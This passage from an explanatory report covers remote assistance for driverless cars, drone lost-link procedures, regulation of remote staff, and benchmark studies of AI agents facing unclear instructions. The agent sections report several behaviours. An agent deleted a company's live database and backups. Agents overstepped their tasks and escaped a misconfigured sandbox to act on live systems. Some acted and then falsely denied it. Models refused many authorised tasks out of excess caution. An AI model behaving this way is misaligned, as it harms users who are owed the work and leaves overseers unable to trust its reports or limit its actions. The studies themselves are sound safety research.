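The legal scholar Bryant Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, questions whether such cars belong in level 4, the industry's category for vehicles that can reach a safe state without human help. He says a car that simply pauses in a traffic lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs in level 3. He also noticed that some stranded cars were blocking others. Agents might then have to free particular cars first, which is hard if the system handles each car separately.

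### How the queue builds up

Suppose 50 agents each take 30 seconds to answer a request from a car, so they can answer 100 requests a minute. If 120 arrive every minute, the queue grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and a new request takes 6 minutes to reach an agent. This delay builds up even though the agents work as fast as before, and all their answers may be correct.

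Ten more agents would have prevented this queue, and so would answers that took 25 seconds instead of 30. If requests fall to 60 a minute after the surge, the agents reduce the backlog by 40 a minute and need another 15 minutes to clear it.

Smith suspects that poor handling of requests can make delays keep growing. Suppose one in ten requests leads to another because a waiting car blocks a second car, which then needs help. The 120 requests a minute would become 133. After half an hour, 1,000 cars would be waiting, and the delay would be 10 minutes.

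On an ordinary day, cars send requests for help for unrelated reasons, so the number of requests stays fairly steady. If 1,000 cars each send one every 20 minutes on average, the agents receive about 50 requests a minute and hardly ever more than 75. Fifty agents seem like more than enough.

A blackout affects all the cars at once. Suppose each of the 1,000 cars now needs an answer after every 5 minutes of driving. The fleet would send 200 requests a minute if no car had to wait, but the agents can still answer only 100. Each car therefore gets an answer once every 10 minutes on average. It drives for 5 of those minutes and stands still for the other 5, so about half the fleet is stationary at any moment, much of it at intersections.

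Adding agents to meet ordinary demand has the same weakness as adding identical sensors, because both assume that problems occur independently. The example also supports Koopman's argument for suspending service early, because the agents could keep up with the remaining cars if the company took slightly more than half off the road.

Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, or one for every 43 cars. If they too needed 30 seconds per request, they could answer 140 requests a minute across all its cities. The actual time per request may be quite different.

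Waymo's main remedy is to reduce the number of questions. It can now mark an area as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context for interpreting a dark signal. It also alerts staff when questions about dark signals suddenly increase, so they can respond sooner.

An example with invented numbers shows why the context helps. Suppose 1 in 1,000 signals is dark on a normal day, and the car's cameras fail to see the light of 1 in 1,000 working signals. When the car detects no light, the chance that the signal is really dark is 50 percent, so it is worth asking a person. If 90 percent of signals in a marked area are dark, the chance rises to 99.99 percent. If the car is wrong, it will still stop before crossing, but drivers with a green light will not expect it to cross.

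If another surge overwhelms the agents, the cars will still need a better way to wait. Pulling over before asking would keep the lane clear, but there is often no free space near a busy intersection. The software could also let the car proceed after a deadline if the way seems clear, but it would then be acting without an answer in the cases it found hardest.

### A wrong answer in Austin

Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus that is showing its stop signals. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a bus picking up pupils in Austin at about 7:55 am on 12 January 2026, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

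The car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the agent answered, and there was no crash.

Waymo had recently corrected a different fault that made its cars pass school buses. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the software sometimes treated its own stopped car as an obstruction to the bus and moved it out of the way. Waymo had updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November 2025. The update could not prevent the January error, in which the car had stopped correctly and moved only after a person gave it the wrong information.

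The question may not have helped, because it combined two questions. An agent could answer "No" because the vehicle did not look like a school bus or because its signals seemed to be off. Separate questions would have shown which part the agent disputed, and the software could have compared that answer with the camera images.

Driverless car companies assured the US senator Edward Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice. His office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), argues that the Austin event casts doubt on that assurance, and asks whether a slow connection gave the agent outdated information. This is unlikely, because Waymo's median one-way delay to its American centres is about 150 milliseconds and the bus stood there long enough for four other vehicles to pass. The investigators have not explained why the agent answered "No".

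Even a reliable agent's answer may not be enough to overrule the car's own evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the camera images make it 80 percent likely that a bus's signals are active, and that agents answer wrongly 2 percent of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is

(0.80 × 0.02) / (0.80 × 0.02 + 0.20 × 0.98) = 7.5 percent

If passing an active bus is 100 times as bad as waiting unnecessarily, the car should move only when the chance that the bus is active is below about 1 percent. A second "No" would lower that chance to 0.17 percent if the two agents' errors are independent. They may not be if both agents look at the same poor image. The car could also wait until the bus leaves, which normally takes a minute or two. The car can act on a single "Yes" because waiting by mistake does little harm.

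The NTSB is also investigating other Austin incidents, including one on 14 January. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reports that the agency is also investigating one on 25 March. The NTSB has not yet published a probable cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

The road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened a separate inquiry on 9 November 2026 into whether the 2025 update had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents happened after the update. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026). It is still unclear how many of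 the incidents followed a wrong answer from an agent.

### Drones that lose their radio link

A car can at least stand still when no answer comes. A drone that loses its radio link is still in the air, so its pilot or manufacturer has to decide beforehand what it will do. A typical small drone follows a preset sequence:

1. It hovers for a few seconds, because many interruptions are short.
2. It climbs to a preset height, which takes it above trees and buildings and may restore the link.
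3. It flies back to its take-off point or to another chosen place.
4. It lands there, or earlier if the battery is nearly empty.

A drone that loses its link to the pilot waits before turning back. The length of the wait is a compromise, since a drone that turned back at every brief interruption would rarely finish a flight, while a long wait uses up the battery. The pilot can usually take over again if the link returns.

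Wind can make a drone's return flight take much longer than its outward flight. Suppose a drone flies at 15 metres per second through the air, with a tailwind of 5 metres per second. It covers 6 kilometres in 5 minutes, but needs 10 minutes to return against the wind. If it has 8 minutes of battery left when the link fails, it cannot get home and needs a closer landing place.

The lost-link procedure can also fail if it relies on equipment that has stopped working. In April 2006 the pilot of a Predator B, a large drone patrolling the US border, accidentally cut off the drone's fuel while switching between control consoles. The pilot did not realise why the drone was losing height and shut down the ground transmitter to trigger the lost-link procedure. The drone was supposed to climb to 15,000 feet and fly to a holding point, but it could not climb without engine power and crashed near Nogales,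 Arizona.

In August 2010 a US Navy Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, lost its link to its operators, and a software fault prevented it from starting its programmed return. It flew about 23 miles and entered restricted airspace near Washington before the operators regained control half an hour later.

Air traffic controllers cannot redirect a drone that has lost its link. They can only move other aircraft out of its way, so they need to know in advance where it will turn, how high it will climb and how long it will circle. A sudden climb may clear a hill but take the drone into the path of another aircraft. In the United States, a drone's transponder can send the code 7400 to show controllers that the link has failed, but the code does not include the planned route.

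Crewed aircraft have a similar arrangement. Under American rules, a pilot who loses radio contact while flying on instruments in cloud generally continues along the route controllers last assigned, at an altitude set by a published rule. Controllers can therefore predict the aircraft's path.

When a drone loses its link to the pilot, European law requires the drone itself to respond predictably. Under Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/945, untethered drones in classes C1 to C3, which weigh less than 25 kilograms, must have a reliable way to recover the link. If they cannot recover it, they must end the flight in a way that reduces the effect on other people. The regulation leaves the exact sequence to the manufacturer, since a landing that is safe over a field may be dangerous over a motorway.

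### What regulators ask about remote staff

California adopted new rules for driverless vehicles on 28 April 2026. The rules require remote assistants to be trained and certified for their tasks and to hold a valid driving licence, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). A foreign licence is acceptable, so assistants can work abroad. Assistants must also be able to immobilise a vehicle and follow instructions from emergency crews.

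The January draft of the California DMV's rules, *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), requires a company to describe how it assigns requests and decides how many agents must be available. For vehicles that have stopped in a fallback state, the company's plan should cover the response time and the number and location of staff. The company must also describe what a vehicle can do if its link fails. The adopted rules apply the requirements for remote assistants to both test vehicles and vehicles in regular service.

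Since 1 July 2026, companies have had to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds. The January draft sets no time limit for answering the vehicles' questions. Like the IMO code for ships, it leaves the company to justify its own arrangements. A fixed limit would be easier to enforce, but it could encourage agents to answer before looking properly.

Companies must also report when a vehicle is immobilised in a traffic lane and whether several stopped at once, which could reveal failures with a shared cause. But an immobilisation counts only if someone has to retrieve the vehicle or drive it, and less than 4 percent of the long stops in the San Francisco outage met that condition. The Public Utilities Commission's separate count of stops of two minutes or more is a better measure of slow answers.

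Senator Markey's office asked seven autonomous vehicle companies where their remote staff work and how much delay their connections have. Only Waymo had agents overseas. Half of its agents work in the Philippines, and they need a local driving licence but not an American one. That matters if road rules differ, though the agent who gave the wrong answer in Austin was in Michigan. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Markey urged federal safety officials to investigate the companies' practices.

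Companies told Markey's office that their average one-way delays ranged from about 100 to 300 milliseconds. Research cited in the office's report suggests that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, but no research or federal standard sets a limit for remote assistance. Tesla's staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour, at which it travels 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds. When a stationary car requests help, the extra tenth of a second needed to reach staff in the Philippines hardly matters compared with minutes spent waiting in a queue.

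None of the seven companies would disclose how often its vehicles need help. Without that figure, a regulator cannot judge whether a company has enough agents. The 50 agents in the earlier example have time to spare when 50 requests arrive a minute, but can answer only half of them when 200 do.

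## Tests of AI agents given unclear instructions

AI agents built on language models often work with nobody watching, whereas a driverless car can usually send a question to someone whose job is to answer it. These agents run commands on servers, change software and make payments, and a few steer physical machines. In 2026 an agent was reportedly working on a test copy of systems at PocketOS, a company that car-rental businesses relied on. Its instruction did not confine it to the test copy, and it deleted the company's live database and backups.

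### Guessing the target

Ji, Zhang and colleagues describe the PocketOS incident in *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) and test how often agents make such guesses. They built 69 routine operations tasks, such as deleting an old branch of code or silencing an alert, and wrote 32 versions of the instruction for each. The versions differ in how clearly they state the action, how exactly they name the target, and whether the action affects a contained system or a shared live one. They tested all the versions on five combinations of a model and a harness (the program that gives the model its tools), which could act without anyone's approval.

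An agent overstepped if it changed the wrong object or did more than the task required. The five combinations overstepped in 27 to 46 percent of all runs, or 56 to 68 percent of the runs in which they acted. Vague targets worsened the results most. When the instruction named the target exactly, 68 percent of the agents' actions were correct and went no further than necessary, compared with only 9 percent for the vaguest targets, such as "the old one".

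The agents acted almost as often on shared live systems (64.0 percent of runs) as on contained ones (65.5 percent), although an action could do more damage on the live systems. Under Horvitz's threshold rule, an agent should need more certainty when a wrong action would do more harm, so the agents should have acted less often on the live systems. Only the wording of the instruction indicated the larger danger, and the agents may have overlooked it.

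Giving an agent a way to ask may help, but the evidence is indirect. The model Codex-5.1-mini asked a question in 31.8 percent of runs with OpenAI's Codex harness and 10.5 percent with the OpenCode harness. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier by offering it as a tool, but they did not compare the same harness with and without that tool. The model overstepped about as often with Codex (32.6 percent of runs) as with OpenCode (32.2 percent), and it acted fully correctly less often (15.5 percent versus 25.3 percent). The extra questions seem to have come in cases the model would have handled safely anyway.

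People may not carefully check the questions an agent asks them. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93 percent of permission requests. Most of those requests may deserve approval, but someone who approves nearly everything can get into the habit of approving without checking carefully, like a nurse who confirms every dose warning.

Agents that operate a desktop computer make similar guesses. *Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 90 tasks, 30 of them ambiguous. In one, the user asked the agent to tidy a folder using a script. The folder held two scripts, and agents often chose one by its name and ran it without reading it, which deleted all the files. On average, the models set out to act on an unsupported assumption in 74 percent of the ambiguous tasks and completed the action in 43 percent.

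These rates are high partly because the researchers refined the tasks until they reliably provoked the behaviour. A weak agent can also look safe in such tests. Two small models attempted such actions in 77 percent of the ambiguous tasks but completed them in only 17 and 20 percent, mostly because they lacked the skill to finish.

### Avoiding harm by luck

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should carry out one task in each pair. The other task differs in a single detail that makes acting wrong, such as a missing account number, a broken tool or two conflicting records, so the agent should refuse or ask. A model gets credit only if it handles both tasks correctly, so a model that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

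The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled 59.5 percent of the pairs, and the models averaged 45.7 percent. They did well on 81 percent of the clear tasks but correctly held back on only 59 percent of the others. Conflicting evidence was the hardest category, averaging 28 percent. In one example, a file's own data gave 2024 as the approved version, while the official register gave 2025. This resembles two sensors that disagree, except that the agent has no voting rule to follow.

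Some agents avoided harm only by luck. Three models ordered a $5 million bank transfer, which failed because the simulated account held too little money. A test that checked only the final balance would have counted all three as safe. Seven models cancelled a flight before they noticed that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. When the problem appeared only during the task, 74 percent of the failures happened after the agent had seen the evidence.

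An agent's report can also mislead the user. In 18 percent of the runs where an agent should have held back, it stopped without saying so or explaining why. In another 2.6 percent, it acted and then claimed that it had not. An operator who believed that claim would lose the time in which the action might still be reversible.

### Asking when nothing is unclear

AgentAbstain's score on clear tasks does not distinguish needless questions from ordinary failures to finish, because both lower it. In *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) measured excessive caution separately. They gave seven models 120 tasks in personnel work and server operations that lacked a needed detail, confirmation or permission, and 24 authorised tasks in which the user had supplied everything. Claude Opus 4.6 carried out only 7 of the 24. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, carried out 22 but stopped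 only 51 percent of the hazardous tasks.

Written instructions to be careful had unpredictable effects. GPT-4o stopped 83 percent of the hazardous tasks with the instructions and 53 percent without them, but the number of authorised tasks it carried out fell from 19 to 1. Both Gemini models improved on both measures.

A check outside the model worked better. Before each action, a separate program verified that no required detail was missing, checked the state of the system, and had a second model judge whether the user had given permission. If something was missing, the agent asked for it, made one limited check or handed the task to a person. With this check, all seven models stopped 87.5 to 91 percent of the hazardous actions and carried out 75 to 92 percent of the authorised ones. There were only 24 authorised tasks, so each one changes the completion rate by about 4 points and differences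 between models are uncertain.

*Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for when an agent needs to ask a question. If one action is acceptable under every plausible reading of a request, the agent should take it. It should ask only when each reading can be satisfied but no single action suits them all. If the request is impossible, the agent should propose the smallest permitted change that would make it possible. The models tested could recognise when a question was needed, but they also asked or proposed changes when a justified action was available. In an emergency, an action that is acceptable under every reading is as valuable as a good fallback state.

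### Limits that nobody mentioned

Agents seem least likely to ask about a limit they don't know exists. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) adapted 48 computer tasks and removed or blurred the goal, the background information or the limits on what the agent could do. They ran five models with four harnesses, three times in each condition, for 20,160 runs in total. Nobody answered the agents' questions, and runs lasted at most 300 seconds.

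| Missing from the instruction | Completed the task | Respected the limits | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Background information | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Limits | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

The 4.7 percent is not evidence of disobedience, since nobody had told the agents the limits, but they could have asked whether any applied. Huang and colleagues estimate that if every agent that asked had received the full instruction, the share that did both would have risen only from 0 to 3.2 percent when the limits were missing. This implies that agents asked in roughly 5 percent of those runs. When the goal was missing, the share would have risen from 12.5 to 36.6 percent, so agents probably asked in about a third of those runs.

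An agent soon has to stop if its instructions don't include a goal, but it keeps working without noticing a problem when they omit a limit. The people who deploy it therefore have to build the important limits into its tools, as hospitals do with hard limits on infusion pumps.

The harness again made a large difference. Across the six incomplete conditions, agents asked in an average of 26.6 percent of runs with the NullClaw harness and 8.5 to 10.7 percent with the other three.

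### How long an answer stays useful

When an agent works on a guess, the answer may come too late to help. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured this by removing a piece of information from an instruction and supplying it at a chosen point in the work. The study used 84 incomplete tasks, four models and more than 6,000 runs. The table gives the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded, for short tasks with software tools (MCP-Atlas) and for code repair (SWE-Bench Pro).

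| When the agent gets the information | Goal, software tools | Goal, code repair | Input, software tools | Input, code repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the start | 80% | 83% | 57% | 83% |
| After 10% of the work | 78% | 86% | 46% | 100% |
| After 30% | 50% | 81% | 36% | 92% |
| After 50% | 44% | 67% | 36% | 79% |
| After 70% | 39% | 81% | 32% | 79% |
| After 90% | 39% | 71% | 25% | 75% |
| Never | 40% | 46% | 33% | 63% |

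Gulati and colleagues conclude that clarifying an agent's goal loses nearly all its value after 10 percent of the work, while clarifying an input, such as which data to use, keeps its value until about 50 percent. The finding about goals holds mainly for the software-tool tasks, where learning the goal after 10 percent of the work raised success by 38 points but learning it after 30 percent raised it by only 10. In code repair, learning the goal after 90 percent of the work still raised success by 25 points, perhaps because an agent can rewrite code that it has not yet released.

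The 50 percent limit for inputs is also weakly supported. In the software-tool tasks, information provided at that point added only 3 points, or about one case out of 28. In code repair, it remained useful to the end. A third set of tasks, from a simulated office, was so difficult that the timing of the goal made no clear difference.

In the waiting model of Scerri and colleagues, these results mean that EQ for the person's answer can fall while the agent works on a wrong guess, so it is often better to ask before the first step that depends on the answer than when the agent gets stuck. The models did not ask this early. In 100 office sessions each, GPT-5.2 asked in 52 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23, on average almost halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

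### What developers tell their models to do

The companies that train these models give them written guidance on such situations. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, acknowledges that waiting for a person can take a lot of time during long autonomous tasks. Anthropic wants Claude to look for ways to avoid the delay, such as sending a question and continuing with other useful work, or making its choices clear and reversible. It also wants Claude to be especially careful before a destructive action, because pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay then.

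The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec separate conversations from automated use. When asking a question would be impractical or impossible, the model should generally do its best despite the ambiguity. OpenAI also wants its models to limit side effects and to prefer actions that people can undo.

Both companies leave the balance to the model's judgement and set no deadline. Ji and colleagues tested two Claude configurations, both using Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic released before the constitution. The weak response to possible damage therefore does not show whether the guidance works.

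A stricter proposal is to let an agent take only reversible actions when nobody entitled to decide is available. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) lends support to this by arguing that accountable people should keep authority over consequential decisions and delegate routine ones with bounded effects. It also argues that changes that are hard to reverse should get more realistic testing and more human attention.

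A rule limiting an agent to reversible actions would be easier to enforce outside the model than a general request for caution. The software running an unattended agent could let it move files to a holding area but not erase them, or prepare a payment but not send it. The rule would have limited the damage at PocketOS if it had also protected the backups, because a deleted database can be restored only while a copy survives.

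An agent also needs correct information about where it is acting, because one that treats its environment as a simulation can treat almost any action as reversible. Krentsel and colleagues describe three evaluation runs, out of 141,006 reviewed, in which Claude models doing hacking exercises reached the internet through a misconfigured test environment. The models, whose instructions stated that they had no internet access, treated the live systems of three organisations as part of the exercise.

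Restricting a system to reversible actions works in an emergency only if such actions are enough. They usually are for a boiler, but a defibrillator under this rule would withhold the shocks it is designed to deliver.

### Tests with a clock

Most of these tests neither limit the agent's time nor penalize it for waiting. In AgentAbstain, an agent passes if it correctly asks a question, whether or not anybody could answer it in time. AM-Bench stops each run after 300 seconds, but nothing gets worse during that time.

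Adding a time limit to a test can reverse the ranking of two agents. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one agent always asks and waits for a correct answer, while another guesses immediately and is right 70 percent of the time. With no time limit, the first scores 100 percent and the second 70. Now suppose that harm occurs after 10 seconds and that response times are exponentially distributed with a mean of 20 seconds. Only 39 percent of the answers arrive in time, so the first agent's score falls to 39 percent while the second's stays at 70.

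Wang and colleagues penalize delay in their model of agents that share one person's attention. They tried their rules with agents running on GPT-6.1 Sol. Each agent had to choose the cheapest of four suppliers without at first knowing the longest acceptable delivery time. It could extract the quotes and calculate the total costs before it had that information. But a separate rule determined when each agent would ask for it, so the case study does not test whether GPT-6.1 Sol can judge for itself when to ask.

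Other researchers have tested agents under time pressure, mostly with clear instructions. *Late but Valuable* (2026) mentions several examples. In Gaia2, which has a simulated clock, models did worse on time-sensitive tasks when they reasoned longer. Real-Time Reasoning Gym uses games that continue while the model thinks, with a fallback move if the model misses the deadline.

Agents also adapt poorly to a deadline they have heard about only once. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) reports on timed negotiations between agents, with 100 negotiations for each condition and time limit. Agents that learned the limit only at the start closed the fewest deals. Those that saw a countdown at every turn closed more, and those that got a plain reminder to act with urgency closed the most. The reminder did not reveal how much time was left, so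 the agents' main difficulty was probably changing their behaviour as time ran out. A harness could supply such reminders, but they might also make an agent skip a question that it still has time to ask.

*Reflex First, Reflect Later* (2025) describes a simulated fire in which an agent had to rescue objects from a room. A GPT-5 agent repeatedly switched which object it was going to fetch and lost time with each switch. Another agent avoided this by scheduling the rescues in advance. Designers of fallback states likewise choose the response before the emergency.

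A test for emergencies would have to measure both speed, as these tests do, and judgement, as the tests of unclear instructions do. Harm would have to grow while the agent waits, and the person it asks might answer late or never. None of the tests above combines these features for an agent that controls a medical device, an aircraft or a chemical plant. The closest setting in *Late but Valuable* is laboratory work, where a chemical reaction or cell culture continues while the model thinks and a late answer can waste the sample.

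### A vision-language model on a small vessel

The ship study by Christensen and colleagues, from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology and Stanford, comes closer to a real emergency. Until an operator takes over, an image-reading model either picks one of up to 15 short paths drawn on the camera view or holds the vessel's position. The model cannot change the voyage plan, and the operator can override it at any time with a joystick, as the IMO code requires for automatic navigation.

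Of the 40 harbour scenes, ten showed a flag that warns of divers, ten a person in the water, ten a fire, and ten a sign such as "keep out". The researchers photographed the first two kinds and used an image generator to add the fires and signs to real photographs. A correct response in this test depends on what the object means, not only on where it is.

GPT-4.1 scored 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how well it described the scenes, and took an average of 5.7 seconds to respond. GPT-5 scored 0.87 at its highest reasoning setting, which took 59 seconds, but it did equally well at a setting that took 30 seconds.

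Choosing a path was harder than describing the scene. At least 11 people judged the options for each scene, and a path counted as acceptable if at least 60 percent of them approved of it.

| Method | Acceptable choices | 95% confidence interval | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, low reasoning, majority of three answers | 68% | 52 to 80% | 16 seconds |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning, majority of three answers | 60% | 45 to 74% | 7 seconds |
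| Always take the path farthest to starboard | 50% | 35 to 65% | Almost none |
| Always hold position | 45% | 31 to 60% | Almost none |

The intervals overlap, so 40 scenes are too few to establish that the model is better than the simple rules. In about a third of the scenes, even the best model chose a path that people did not find acceptable. The rules were also simpler than a modern ship's collision-avoidance system, which combines radar with other sensors.

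In the ten fire scenes, the researchers simulated the vessel moving at 1 knot. After 60 seconds, the model's choices had taken it an average of 3.5 metres farther from the fire, while keeping to the original course had brought it 4.3 metres closer. After 10 seconds, however, the model's choices had brought the vessel slightly closer to the fire than holding position would have. The simulation starts when the vessel begins to follow the path, so it leaves out the 16 seconds the model takes to decide. At 1 knot, a vessel covers about 8 metres in that time, which is more than the average gain.

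The models did worst with small, unfamiliar objects. Most of the poorest descriptions came from scenes with a diver flag, which models often misidentified as an ordinary buoy. Some then gave sensible general advice, such as to slow down, without recognising the danger. An operator who read only the advice could believe that the model had interpreted the scene correctly.

Christensen and colleagues also tried the whole sequence five times on a small research vessel, with a diver flag in the water. They raised the alert by hand, so these runs did not test whether the system would notice the flag. The model took about 30 seconds to choose a path, the vessel followed it, and an operator then took over and brought the vessel to the dock. Thirty seconds is too long if the operator can take over sooner, and a vessel moving at 10 knots would travel about 150 metres in that time. The researchers recommend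 a model that answers in under 10 seconds and keeps reassessing the scene, with a slower model for cases that leave more time.

All the models in the study ran on remote servers. If the vessel loses its connection to shore, it may lose access to both the operator and the model. Christensen and colleagues therefore suggest testing smaller models that can run on board.
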